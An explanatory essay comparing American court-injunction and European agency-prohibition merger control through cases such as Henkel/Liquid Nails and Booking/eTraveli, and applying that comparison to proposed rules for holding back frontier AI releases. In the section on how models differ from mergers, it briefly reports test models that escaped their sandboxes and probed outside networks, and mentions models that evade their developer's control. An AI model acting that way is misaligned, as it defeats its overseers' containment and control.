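# Court Injunction or Agency Prohibition: Who Should Be Able to Stop a Merger, or a Frontier AI Release, When the Waiting Period Ends

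## Merger waiting periods, AI release holds and the power behind them

Under merger control, a part of competition law, companies that plan a large merger or takeover must first report it to a public authority, a step called premerger notification. They must then hold off completing the deal for a set time, the waiting period, while officials assess whether it would harm competition. In the United States, the waiting period dates from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice share the reviews. In the European Union, the European Commission, the Union's executive, reviews the larger deals under Regulation 139/2004.

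In 2026 members of Congress began to draft a comparable government power over artificial intelligence, to stop the release of the most capable models or suspend one already in use. The drafts differ on whether an official or a judge should hold that power, and merger law has had examples of both for decades.

### Why companies have to wait

Before 1976 the US government could sue to undo a merger, but it often found out too late to prevent one. Baer (1996), then head of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, described this period in a speech for the Act's twentieth anniversary. Congress had in mind the case of El Paso Natural Gas, the sole supplier of gas to California, which bought a pipeline company that wanted to sell there too. The Justice Department sued, and after seven years the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give the company up "without delay". The divestiture took another ten years.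 By one estimate El Paso made $10 million for each year it kept the company.

Part of the trouble was that once a deal closes, the buyer moves staff, shuts plants, ends research programmes and replaces trademarks, and after a few years no separate company remains for a court to restore. Peter Rodino, the Act's main sponsor in the House, compared undoing a merger to trying "to unscramble an omelet". *Merger Antitrust Law* (Collins, 2026), a set of Georgetown course notes, still quotes the remark. In a study cited by Baer, the economist Kenneth Elzinga judged the relief the government won "unsuccessful" or "deficient" in 90% of cases. In three of the four cases that came out well, the government had stopped the deal before completion.

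Baer also argues that officials missed most bad mergers until it was too late. Between 1956 and 1971 the government brought 167 merger challenges but asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that keeps things as they are until the case is decided, in only 50. He infers that it failed to detect close to 70% in time. The figures don't quite show that, since an agency can know about a deal and still lack the evidence or the nerve to seek an emergency order. He was also praising a programme that he helped to run. But his account of the FTC's first attempt at a remedy is hard to dismiss. In 1969 the FTC set up a notification scheme but had no authority to make companies wait, so they could file their papers and close the deal while FTC staff were still asking for documents.

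In the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, Congress added a waiting period but did not give the agencies the power to block a merger. As Collins stresses, the Act is procedural. It left that power with the courts and did not change the legal test for an unlawful merger.

### The two clocks

In the United States, the 2026 filing threshold is met when a deal leaves the buyer holding more than $133.9 million of the target's shares and assets. For deals up to $535.5 million, the companies must also meet a size test, according to The Global Legal Post's *Merger Control Law Guide* (2026). Once both sides have filed, they must wait 30 calendar days before closing, or 15 for a cash tender offer, in which the buyer bids directly to shareholders. If the agency asks for more information within that time (a "second request"), the wait continues until the companies have substantially complied and then for up to 30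 more days. Under the U.S. Code (2017), only a federal district court can extend it further. Closing early can cost $53,088 for each day of the violation.

In practice, the wait is longer than the statutory periods. According to the Global Legal Post, companies typically spend several months producing millions of documents to answer a second request, so they set much of the pace themselves. Agency staff who need more than the first 30 days may suggest that the buyer withdraw its filing and file again, which restarts the 30-day period. After a second request, staff almost always ask for a timing agreement, a contract in which the companies promise not to close for some further weeks. The model agreement that the Justice Department published in July 2026 requires them to wait at least 60 days after compliance, twice the statutory period. Collins, who has represented companies in these reviews,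 sees little reason for anyone to sign it.

Under the European Union (2004) merger regulation, companies must notify the Commission of a deal if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have turnover above €250 million within the Union. A second, lower set of thresholds covers deals that affect several member states. The Commission then has 25 working days for an initial review, or 35 if the companies offer concessions or a member state asks to take the case. If it has serious doubts, it opens an in-depth review lasting up to 90 more working days, which late concessions and agreed extensions can increase to 125. The count stops if a company's own failings force the Commission to demand information by formal decision. Without extensions, the two stages total 115 working days, or 23 weeks if there are no public holidays.

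Few deals get that far. According to the European Commission's public guide, *Mergers procedures*, more than 90% of reviews end in the first stage. Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*, put the share of deals that reach the in-depth stage at 3%. Collins notes that for most of the deals companies report in Washington, neither agency asks to investigate.

In both the EU and the United States, merging companies may go ahead if the authority lets its deadline pass, but they get more legal protection in the EU. The EU regulation treats the deal as if the Commission had approved it. Under the American statute, an agency that did nothing can still sue later, and so can state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. The Global Legal Post calls a government suit after the waiting period has expired "highly unusual", but under US law the companies never receive an approval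 they can rely on.

### One deal, two endings

Suppose an American maker of hospital ventilators agrees to buy its Dutch rival for $6 billion. Both sell heavily in America and Europe, and they file in Washington and Brussels on the same day. The FTC sends a second request in the fourth week, and the companies take four months to answer it. Their answer starts a final 30-day wait. The European Commission opens an in-depth review after five weeks and has eighteen weeks to finish it. The companies wait about half a year under either process, and by the end officials in both cities have read much the same documents and concluded that hospitals would pay more.

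That conclusion is not binding in the United States. The FTC explains in its guide to merger review that the parties can close at the end of the waiting period unless a court order stops them. To block the deal, the agency therefore has to sue and persuade a federal judge to grant an injunction. If the judge refuses and no higher court steps in, the ventilator makers complete their deal and the government is back where it was before 1976, trying to break up a finished merger.

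In the EU, the European Commission can block a merger itself by issuing a prohibition decision, which is binding without a judge's approval. The companies can challenge the decision in the General Court and then in the Court of Justice, but the EU Merger Regulation bars them from closing until the deal is cleared, so they must stay separate while they litigate. If the court annuls the decision, the companies still need clearance. The Commission examines the merger again under current market conditions, and a new 25-day count begins.

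Under the American court-injunction structure, the agency can investigate a merger and sue to stop it, but only a judge can block it. Under the European agency-prohibition structure, the agency issues the binding block and courts review it afterwards. Lawmakers can also combine the two in a mixed structure, where the agency imposes a short hold, or triggers an automatic one, that expires unless a judge confirms it.

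### Four questions to ask of any system

The length of the wait made very little difference in the ventilator makers' case. Four other factors decided it, and they are worth asking about in any system for holding something back.

In both the US and the EU, the authority must act before the deadline or the merger can go ahead. The EU rule, unlike the US one, bans closing until the merger is cleared, but it treats the merger as cleared if the authority doesn't decide in time. Without that clause, it would be a licensing system in which officials could hold up a deal indefinitely by doing nothing.

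Who decides? A judge in one city and the Commission in the other.

The American and EU legal tests for blocking a merger are similar. American law prohibits mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and the EU regulation prohibits those that "would significantly impede effective competition". But the FTC has to convince a court before it can block a merger, whereas the European Commission can prohibit one itself, in a decision that it may later have to defend in court.

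Merger regimes also differ in whether the hold lasts while someone challenges the decision, which determines who bears the burden of delay. In the EU the companies bear it, because the ban stays in place through the litigation. In the US, an agency that has lost before the judge needs another court order quickly, or the companies can close the deal while it appeals.

### What a release hold would be

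A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Its developer can host the model on servers it controls and let customers send requests to it. It can also make an open-weight release, which means publishing the model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to copy and run.

A release hold is either a wait the government imposes before such a model can be released or a government order suspending one already released. The wait resembles the merger waiting period. The suspension is closer to an order against a merger that has already closed, and it is the form Americans have seen in practice. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, halted access to two of them on 12 June 2026 because of US export-control restrictions and restored it on 1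 July.

Proposed AI legislation already repeats the split between Washington and Brussels. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House proposal under which the Department of Homeland Security could itself order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would instead require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend a model, even after the department's own officials had found an imminent danger, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Senate negotiators also want a power to block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

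Under Anthropic's draft, as Business Today describes it, the process starts when an independent evaluator identifies an imminent risk, rather than with a filing as in merger law. The evaluator must report the risk to Commerce within 72 hours, and the request to a judge follows that report. A government can evidently have the power to stop a release without a waiting period, much as the FTC in 1969 had merger notification without one, but it might not use that power in time. The El Paso history suggests that an authority that learns of the danger after the event spends years repairing the damage.

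### Where a model is unlike a merger

Merger law makes companies wait because officials cannot easily undo a merger. That reason is weaker for a hosted model. The developer can cut off access in a day, as Anthropic's June suspension shows, and restore it just as fast, though any harm that users did in the meantime remains. The reason is stronger for an open-weight release than for a merger. El Paso eventually gave up the pipeline company it had acquired, and the government's own lawyer thought the result a success, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of strangers have copied. An order that arrives after publication can do little more than stop the developer from distributing further copies, so a hold on open weights only works if it comes before release.

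Delay also hurts a model developer more than it hurts merging companies. Companies in a merger review lose opportunities, their managers are distracted and their legal fees mount, and some abandon the deal once they learn that the agency is likely to sue. Still, a ventilator factory is worth roughly the same in September as it was in March. A frontier model can lose much of its commercial value within weeks, because its price depends on being ahead and competitors keep releasing better ones. If a model were held for the 23 weeks of a full European Commission merger review, its developer might have no reason left to release it. A temporary hold can then amount to a final ban, so whoever orders it has in effect decided the case. The EU regulation partly addresses this problem for mergers by letting the Commission lift the ban on closing early, on request, after weighing what the suspension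 does to the companies against the threat to competition. A release hold would need a similar exception, with requests decided within days.

The harms also differ. A bad merger raises prices, usually by amounts that economists can estimate. Baer credited one FTC settlement, over a merger of drug companies, with saving consumers $30 million or more a year. The Anthropic draft covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that evade their developer's control, and it sets the bar for intervention at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or severely injured. Harm on that scale can happen all at once, and refunds can't undo it. It is also harder to prove beforehand. The FTC can call customers as witnesses and present the companies' own emails about prices, while an official who wants to stop a model has test results and a forecast of what unknown people will do with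 it. This may be a reason to leave the decision to an agency that employs people who can interpret the tests, but it may also be a reason to have a judge examine the forecast before the government shuts down a product.

A merger cannot raise prices until the companies begin to act as one, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Business Today lists among the industry's recent lapses test models that escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and probed outside networks. A hold on release would not have applied to those models, because they had not been released. Anthropic's draft does cover these earlier stages, but by barring every other federal agency from halting a model's development or internal use on its own authority.

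## The case for the courts: how US agencies block a merger

An American agency that concludes a merger is unlawful can negotiate with the companies or sue them. *Unit 3B. Merger Antitrust Litigation* (Collins, 2026) lists four ways a review can end: the agency closes its investigation, the two sides settle, the companies give up the deal, or the dispute goes to court. Problem mergers typically end in a settlement. But the terms of a settlement, and a company's decision to give up, depend on what both sides expect a judge to do, so court procedure affects even deals that never reach court.

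### From the end of the wait to a ruling

The Justice Department sues under section 15 of the Clayton Act, which directs government lawyers to go to court to "prevent and restrain" antitrust violations. The FTC sues under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, after its commissioners vote that they have "reason to believe" a company is breaking the law or about to. Both agencies file in federal district court, where federal trials are ordinarily held.

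Filing the suit does not stop the deal, so the agency usually asks for a temporary restraining order on the same day. Under the federal rules, the order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for 14 more. The companies almost always agree to a longer one because they need time to gather evidence. Agency staff have spent months questioning customers and rivals by then, while the companies, as Collins points out, cannot demand evidence from outsiders until the agency has sued. The agreed order typically runs until a few days after the ruling, which gives a losing agency time to ask an appeals court to intervene.

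Both sides then take depositions and hire economists. At the hearing, the judge listens to live witnesses, for between five and fifteen days in the FTC's recent cases. The opinions that follow run from 53 pages in the Microsoft case to 169 in the one that stopped the fashion company Tapestry from buying Capri. The loser can appeal at once, but the appeals court will not overturn the judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong.

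One judge decides a Justice Department case, usually in a single proceeding that combines the preliminary injunction hearing and the full trial. In an FTC case, the district judge traditionally decided only whether to pause the deal. An administrative law judge employed by the FTC ruled on whether the merger was lawful, and the case then went to the commissioners, who were usually the same people who had voted to sue. On appeal, a court had to accept the commissioners' findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

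The FTC's formal power was therefore close to the European Commission's, but the FTC needed a judge to keep the companies apart during its own trial. Once the judge had ruled on whether to block the merger temporarily, one side or the other nearly always gave up, so the power to impose a temporary hold mattered more in practice than the power to make the final decision.

States and private plaintiffs can sue to block a merger even when the federal agencies don't. In July 2026, twelve state attorneys general sued to block Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery after the Justice Department had declined to, and the judge set a trial for March 2027. Judges are reluctant to stop a deal at a private plaintiff's request once a federal agency has examined it.

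### What the agency has to show

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), ordinary plaintiffs who want a preliminary injunction must show that they are likely to win the case, that without the injunction they are likely to suffer harm that money can't repair, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that an injunction serves the public interest. The Court called such an injunction "an extraordinary remedy never awarded as of right".

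The Justice Department faces an easier version of the usual test for a preliminary injunction. Judges either presume irreparable harm or don't require the department to show it, and Collins knows of no merger case in which the companies' private interests outweighed the public's once the agency had shown it would probably win. So the only real issue is whether the department is likely to win.

Congress wrote a separate test for the FTC. Under section 13(b), a judge may grant the injunction if, "weighing the equities and considering the Commission's likelihood of ultimate success", it would be in the public interest. The text does not mention irreparable harm. Some appeals courts have also read the rest of the test in the FTC's favor, holding that the agency need only raise questions "so serious, substantial, difficult and doubtful" that they deserve thorough study. The D.C. Circuit, the federal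 appeals court in Washington, used this reading in 2001 against Heinz's purchase of Beech-Nut, a rival maker of baby food, and again in 2008, when it revived the FTC's case against the merger of two organic grocery chains, Whole Foods and Wild Oats. The reading made sense if the real trial was going to happen at the FTC, since the judge only had to keep the companies apart until then.

Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented in the Whole Foods case. He argued that Congress told judges to consider the FTC's likelihood of success, and that a case can raise hard questions without being likely to succeed.

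Merging companies gained another argument from *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), in which the National Labor Relations Board sought an injunction to reinstate workers whom Starbucks had fired during a union drive. Lower courts had required little more than a plausible legal theory from the Board. The Supreme Court held that judges must apply the ordinary four-part test unless Congress has clearly told them not to. Lawyers for merging companies say the "serious questions" reading is as lenient as the test those lower courts used. The FTC replies, fairly, that the labour statute lets judges grant whatever relief is "just and proper", whereas in section 13(b) Congress spelled out what they should weigh. In May 2025, the federal appeals court for the western states still described the FTC's burden as lighter than a private litigant's, as WilmerHale lawyers note on Mondaq, but it ruled against the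 FTC in that case, which concerned Microsoft's purchase of the game publisher Activision.

The "serious questions" wording probably decides few cases. Collins (2025), in *Class 4 Homework Assignment*, a model memorandum for his students, concludes that no modern court has granted an injunction on "serious questions" alone, and that judges now hold the FTC to much the same standard as the Justice Department. He also warns that judges do this by habit and that no binding rule requires it. A judge new to merger cases could still take the lenient wording literally, and a company deciding whether to fight has to allow for that.

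### How market shares shift the burden

Judges decide whether the agency is likely to win by following three steps from *United States v. Baker Hughes*, a 1990 D.C. Circuit decision about underground drilling rigs. Clarence Thomas wrote that opinion and, later, the *Starbucks* opinion.

The government first has to show that the merger would leave too few competitors in a properly defined market. In the ventilator example, suppose that five companies supply American hospitals, with 35%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 10% of sales, and the two largest want to merge. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. Before the deal the index is 1,225 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 100, or 2,450. Afterwards the merged company has 60%, and the index is 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 100, or 4,200. Under the two agencies' 2023 merger guidelines,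 a deal is presumptively unlawful if it takes the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. This one raises it by 1,750, so the judge presumes that it would harm competition.

The companies then have to produce evidence that the market shares are misleading. They might show that the 25% came from one emergency order that won't recur, or that a Korean manufacturer already has regulatory approval and could be selling to the same hospitals within a year. The higher the shares, the more evidence they need. The government lost *Baker Hughes* despite high concentration because a few sales could swing shares in the small market for drilling rigs, the buyers were sophisticated, and other manufacturers could enter.

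If the companies succeed, the government must present more evidence that prices would rise or quality would fall. The government carries the burden of persuasion throughout, so if the judge is undecided, the merger goes ahead. In practice, the evidence comes in all at once, and judges use the steps mainly to organise their opinions.

### The Liquid Nails case

In April 2025 Henkel, the German company that makes Loctite, agreed to buy Liquid Nails from the private equity firm American Industrial Partners for $725 million. Liquid Nails was Henkel's main American rival in construction adhesive, the heavy-duty glue used to attach drywall or subflooring. Both sides expected trouble, so they wrote a breakup fee into the contract and allowed almost eighteen months for approval, according to Mondaq's *Nail In The Coffin For Construction Adhesive Deal*.

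The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to sue that December. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2025), filed in New York, the FTC asked the judge to rule on the merger itself and block it permanently. It did not seek a preliminary injunction or open a parallel case at the agency. Henkel and the seller accepted a restraining order that barred them from closing until the eighth day after a judgment in their favour.

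Much of the trial concerned which products belonged in the market. The FTC counted only cartridges sold through shops such as Home Depot, Lowe's and Ace Hardware. The companies said this market was too narrow, because it left out distributors that sell to professional builders, and too broad, because it combined cheap and premium glues that hardly compete. According to Mondaq's *Henkel/Liquid Nails*, the judge sided with the FTC after hearing its economic analysis, which used a 2022 supply shortage as a natural experiment. She also noted that the companies had long treated shops as a separate channel in their planning.

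On that definition the merged company would have had 84% of sales by value and 92% by volume. Its share by value alone would have put the index at 7,056 (84 squared) or more, nearly four times the guideline threshold. The companies replied that the big retailers could resist higher prices and that other glue makers would compete, but the evidence went against them. DAP, a well-known maker of caulk and sealant, had tried and failed to get its adhesive into Lowe's. A buyer for the Menards chain testified that retailers would not "have a lot of recourse" if prices went up. In its own files, Henkel called Liquid Nails its "#1 Competitor in Construction Adhesives".

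The judge found three likely harms, each enough on its own to block the deal: pressure on prices, the loss of direct rivalry between the brands, and less choice in stores as retailers cut their ranges. She issued the permanent injunction on 14 August 2026, after a seven-day trial and a few weeks before the contract's termination date. The companies had asked for a trial in late May so that they could close on time if they won, but it took place in July.

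WilmerHale's lawyers count only four recent merger suits before this case in which the FTC sought a permanent injunction in federal court, and in all four the merger had already closed. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has since said that the agency will take all its merger challenges to federal court. He argued that enforcement has more credibility when the final decision-maker "is not the person making the accusation" (quoted in Nagley, 2026, *FTC's New Litigation Strategy Sticks*). *FTC Foregoes Administrative Proceeding Option, Indicating Procedural Changes to Merger Enforcement* (Diessel, Bensur and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar complaint from critics back to a 2017 House report. It describes their charge that the two-track system gave the FTC "two bites" at the same merger, while the Justice Department got one.

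The FTC also had practical reasons for the switch. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), companies can go straight to a district court to challenge the constitutionality of the agency's in-house tribunal, so FTC lawyers could find themselves handling three proceedings at once. The switch also makes settlement easier, because the commissioners could not join settlement talks while they were the final judges of a case. Collins thinks the switch was likely even without the constitutional challenges, because the two sitting commissioners believe that an agency under the president's control should not be both prosecutor and judge.

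In exchange, the FTC gave up two advantages. It must now prove that the merger is unlawful to get a permanent injunction, where before it had to show only that it would probably succeed in proving this. The Federal Rules of Evidence also apply in full, so its lawyers can't rely as freely on hearsay and whole interview transcripts from the investigation. The evidence included an 84% market share and a file of damaging memos, so neither change was likely to hurt the FTC much. A closer case would be a better test of how much the new policy weakens its position.

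The policy is also less secure than one victory makes it look. Congress allowed the FTC to seek permanent injunctions "in proper cases" without defining the phrase, and the agency has had to defend its freedom to skip its own tribunal, as it did in an appeal over advertising for Prevagen, a memory supplement (FTC, 2025). Future commissioners could return to the old method without asking Congress. For now, Ferguson is discouraging companies from contesting the switch. In September 2026 he warned that doing so risked making "your life more difficult", according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. That warning seems inconsistent with his argument for neutral judges.

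### A heart valve and a mattress chain

The FTC used the older method when it sued to stop Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart valves, from buying JenaValve for $945 million. According to the FTC's *Litigation Status Report* (2026), the agency filed its complaint on 6 August 2025. The court issued a temporary restraining order the next day, held a hearing over eight days in November, and granted a preliminary injunction on 9 January 2026. Edwards then dropped the deal.

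JenaValve was testing a device that replaces a leaking aortic valve without open-heart surgery, and Edwards had already bought the developer of the only other such device in American clinical trials. Neither device was on sale yet, so there were no ordinary market shares, and the judge declined to rest the ruling on a presumption based on market concentration. According to A&O Shearman's *Federal District Court Grants Preliminary Injunction Blocking Pre-Commercial Heart Valve Acquisition* (2026), the decision relied on direct evidence that the two development programmes were competing, and on the risk that a single owner would slow them down. Edwards argued that the merger would get the treatment to patients sooner and save lives. The judge found that claim unverified and speculative, and noted that JenaValve was already close to regulatory approval on its own.

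The FTC lost when it sued in July 2024 to stop Tempur Sealy, a mattress maker, from buying Mattress Firm, the largest American mattress chain. Tempur Sealy mostly made mattresses and Mattress Firm sold them, so there was no combined market share like the one that defeated Henkel. The FTC had to persuade a judge in Texas that Tempur Sealy would use the shops to squeeze out rival manufacturers. After a seven-day hearing, the judge refused the injunction on 31 January 2025. The FTC said it would not seek an emergency order while it considered an appeal, and the companies closed the deal.

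An official asking a judge to hold back an AI model would have no market shares and no presumption to start from, so the Edwards and Tempur Sealy cases are a better guide than Henkel. The Edwards ruling shows that a judge can act without either. But the clinical trials in that case gave the court two identifiable rivals and a record of what each had done. The Tempur Sealy case depended more on how one company would choose to behave later.

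### Why leave it to a judge

The most basic argument for the American arrangement is that two companies are free to carry out a contract unless doing so breaks the law, and a government that claims it does should have to prove that to someone with no stake in the answer. An agency that has spent a year investigating a deal has a stake, because its staff have built the theory of harm and its leaders have endorsed it. By then, even honest officials will find it hard to look at the evidence afresh.

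A judge can tell the government that its case is failing. In 2023 the Justice Department was trying to stop the lock maker Assa Abloy from buying a competing business from Spectrum Brands. According to Collins, the judge paused the trial without being asked and told the department that it was losing, and the two sides settled within days. Where the same officials investigate and decide, nobody plays that role until the companies appeal, and by then the merger has usually collapsed.

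Defenders also argue that the need to win in court stops agencies from bringing weak cases. Suing is expensive. The FTC has asked Congress for $68.4 million and 250 full-time staff for all its merger work in fiscal 2027, and one contested case can occupy a large team for most of a year. Officials who know that opposing lawyers will cross-examine their economist have a reason to drop a theory that won't survive it. This is plausible but hard to verify, because nobody publishes a list of the suits an agency decided against. The same pressure must also stop some good cases, and it gives wealthy companies a better chance of an easy settlement. The screening is imperfect, since the FTC has brought suits that failed, including those against Tempur Sealy and Microsoft. But even if those suits were mistakes, the companies kept their deals.

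Open argument also lets a company hear the evidence against it, even if it loses. In Henkel's case, both sides could challenge the market definition, question the Menards buyer and read a reasoned opinion that an appeals court could review.

### The objections

Critics of the system point out that merger cases often never reach a judge's final decision, because the preliminary ruling ends the dispute. Collins has found no case in the last forty years in which companies went on to a full trial after a preliminary injunction blocked their merger. Financing expires, employees leave, and the contract reaches its termination date. Agencies also give up when they lose. Since 1980, the Justice Department has not taken a merger case to trial after being refused a preliminary injunction. In the Tempur Sealy case, the FTC's own lawyers conceded that the preliminary ruling "almost always obviates the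 need for further administrative proceedings".

Judges have largely answered this by treating the preliminary hearing as the trial. Because they know what effect their ruling will have, they demand a full record before making it. Under the FTC's new policy there may be no preliminary ruling at all, as in the Henkel case. But the process can still be slow. Sixteen months passed between Henkel's agreement and the judgment, and if the companies had won, they would have had only weeks left to close. A ruling on the merits doesn't protect the companies' freedom to merge if it comes after the deal has expired, so this defence of the courts works only if they rule quickly.

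Another reasonable objection is that district judges are generalists. A judge may hear a drug trial one week and a merger the next, and may never have heard an antitrust economist testify. The FTC regularly argues that judges should defer to its expertise for this reason. But much of the evidence that decided the Henkel case was of a kind any experienced judge can weigh: sales memos, a buyer's testimony, and a competitor's failed attempt to get onto the shelves. Collins reports that most judges without merger experience have studied the recent opinions and followed the same procedure. The objection is stronger when the outcome depends on technical evidence that laypeople can't assess, and the judge has to choose between two experts who disagree. Test results for an AI model could easily be evidence of that sort.

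Agencies also have some choice of court. Collins believes that both now avoid the District of Columbia, where the judges know merger law well and the precedents are demanding, though he concedes that nothing on the public record confirms it. An agency that can pick an inexperienced court gains some of the power that the system is supposed to withhold from it. The results so far are mixed, as the FTC won against Edwards in the District of Columbia and lost against Tempur Sealy in Texas. Congress could remove the choice by naming a single court, as Anthropic's draft AI bill would.

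## The case for the agency: how the European Commission prohibits a merger

The European Commission can block a merger without asking a court. Its competition department, DG COMP, investigates the deal. The College of Commissioners, the Commission's political leadership, then takes the final decision, according to The Global Legal Post. The College has one member from each of the 27 EU countries. Prohibitions are rare. Elliott and colleagues count 33 since 1990, out of almost 10,000 notified deals. The Commission prohibited none in 2025 and cleared 97% of cases without asking for changes, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*.

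The rules are in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), and almost all of them were recently applied to Booking Holdings, the owner of Booking.com. In November 2021, Booking announced that it would buy eTraveli, a Swedish company that runs flight-booking sites, for €1.63 billion, as Wolters Kluwer's *The EC Prohibits the Booking/eTraveli Merger* recounts. Booking had 60–70% of the European market for hotel rooms sold through online travel agencies, but eTraveli mainly sold flights, so the Commission, unlike the FTC with Henkel, could not point to a combined share. Its theory was that travellers who bought a flight from Booking would also book their hotel there, and that rival hotel sites would find it even harder to catch up.

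### From filing to accusation

Booking filed on 10 October 2022. Article 7 of the regulation barred it from closing the deal both before that date and afterwards, until the Commission approved it. The ban has few exceptions. A buyer that bids for a listed company may take the shares at once if it notifies the Commission promptly and does not vote the shares. The packaging group Tetra Laval acquired nearly all of Sidel, a French maker of bottling machines, this way in 2001. A company can also ask the Commission to lift the ban for its deal, even before it files, but the Commission rarely agrees. It did so in March 2023 so that UBS could rescue Credit Suisse.

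A company that closes a merger early without permission risks a fine of up to 10% of its turnover. For a company with €5 billion in turnover, the maximum is €500 million. The American penalty, at $53,088 a day, would take about thirty years to reach that amount.

The Commission opened an in-depth review on 16 November 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow. Under Article 6, it must end such a review with a formal decision unless the companies prove that they have abandoned the merger, whereas American officials can let a waiting period expire without giving reasons.

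Hotels and competing travel sites told officials that they feared the deal would strengthen Booking further. In June 2023 the Commission sent Booking a statement of objections, which sets out its case against a merger. A company that receives one can reply, consult the Commission's file and ask for an oral hearing, as The Brussels Times' *EU warns nickel takeover could spike stainless steel costs, restrict competition* explains about a later case. Under Article 18, the Commission may base its decision only on objections that the company has had a chance to answer, so officials must put any new theory to the company before using it.

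Merging companies therefore see the evidence against them, except for other firms' business secrets, before the Commission rules. They have less opportunity to challenge that evidence than they would in an American court. The hearing is private, nobody testifies under oath, and Booking's lawyers could not call a hostile hotelier as a witness.

Booking also offered concessions, proposing to show travellers hotel offers from competing sites on the checkout page they see after buying a flight. The Commission rejected this because the way Booking would select and rank those offers was not transparent or neutral enough, according to Euronews' *EU Commission blocks Booking's planned acquisition of eTraveli over antitrust concerns* (2023). The regulation's preamble calls for such commitments to "entirely eliminate" the problem.

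### Who signs the prohibition

The Commission must consult the member states before it prohibits a deal. Each sends one or two officials from its competition authorities to an advisory committee, which the Commission chairs. The members normally receive the draft decision at least ten working days before they meet, and they vote on it if necessary. The Commission can overrule them, but it must take "the utmost account" of their opinion, tell them how it has done so, and publish the opinion alongside the decision.

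The draft then goes to the commissioners, who decide as a group, by simple majority if they vote. They prohibited the Booking deal on 25 September 2023. Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner standing in for the competition commissioner, said that "bans are rare" and that this was the first of the year. According to Mondaq's *EU General Court Upholds The Prohibition Of Booking/eTraveli*, it was also the first ever that the Commission based only on the risk that a company would use its strength in one market to help itself in a neighbouring one.

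The prohibition, issued under Article 8(3), bound Booking as soon as the Commission notified the company. If Booking had already completed the purchase, the Commission could have used Article 8(4) to make it sell eTraveli and imposed temporary measures in the meantime. The Commission prohibited Tetra Laval's purchase of Sidel in October 2001 and a few months later ordered the company to dispose of the shares it had bought. The Justice Department would have had to ask a judge for such an order.

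Article 14 also lets the Commission fine companies up to 1% of their turnover for giving it misleading information, even through carelessness. On 8 October 2026 it fined the building-materials company Kingspan €40 million over its answers in the 2021 review of a purchase. Kingspan had abandoned the deal long before the fine. Legal 500's *Getting The Process Right* (2026) counts this as the fourth such fine since 2004. The largest was €110 million, against Facebook, which had told the Commission it could not reliably match its users' accounts with WhatsApp accounts, although some of its staff knew it could.

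### A deadline the Commission can miss

In return for these powers, the Commission has to meet a deadline, and Article 10(6) clears any merger it has not decided on by then. To stop a deal, officials have to finish the investigation, write out their reasons and get them through the committee and the College in time.

The deadline can move, however. In September 2025 the Chinese-controlled mining company MMG filed its plan to buy Anglo American's nickel business, and the Commission opened an in-depth review that November. Three weeks later the Commission stopped the clock because the companies had not supplied information on time (*EU pauses investigation of Anglo, MMG nickel deal*, 2025). The pause lasted almost nine months, according to Hirst's *MMG sees EU restart probe of Brazilian nickel mine acquisition* (2026). By the end of November 2026 the deadline had moved again, to 27 January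 2027, if EconoTimes' *EU Extends Review of MMG's Up-to-$500 Million Anglo American Nickel Deal* (2026) is right.

The count of days in the Booking review must have been paused too, because the in-depth stage lasted ten months and the regulation allows at most 125 working days. The Commission can pause the count only when a company is at fault, and the company can restart it by answering. But the Commission decides what to ask for and whether the answer is complete, which gives it some influence over its own deadline. The count also starts only when the filing is complete, and Booking filed eleven months after it announced the deal.

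### What the judges check

On 5 December 2023, Booking asked the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the prohibition. Such a lawsuit does not suspend the Commission's decision. Judges may suspend it in exceptional cases, but that would help a merging company little, because it still could not close the deal without clearance. The court cannot grant clearance, even if the company wins.

The judges have more power over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase. If Kingspan appeals, as it has indicated it will, the court can replace the Commission's €40 million fine with a figure of its own. But the court could not substitute its own view of Booking's €1.63 billion purchase for the Commission's. It could only review whether the evidence was good enough to support the Commission's view.

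The courts worked out what "good enough" means in three disputes. In 1999 the Commission prohibited Airtours, a British package-holiday company, from buying its competitor First Choice. The Commission predicted that the three remaining large tour operators would each offer fewer holidays, without needing to agree to do so. In 2002 the General Court examined how the holiday market worked, found that the evidence did not support the prediction, and annulled the decision.

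Later that year it annulled the prohibition of Tetra Laval's purchase of Sidel. Tetra Laval dominated carton packaging, and the Commission expected it to push its carton customers towards Sidel's plastic-bottle machines. The Commission appealed, complaining that the judges had substituted their own opinion for its expertise. The Court of Justice, which hears appeals on points of law, ruled against the Commission in 2005. It accepted that the Commission has some latitude in economic matters, but said judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. It also held that the quality of the evidence matters more when the predicted harm is further in the future and depends on a longer chain of events.

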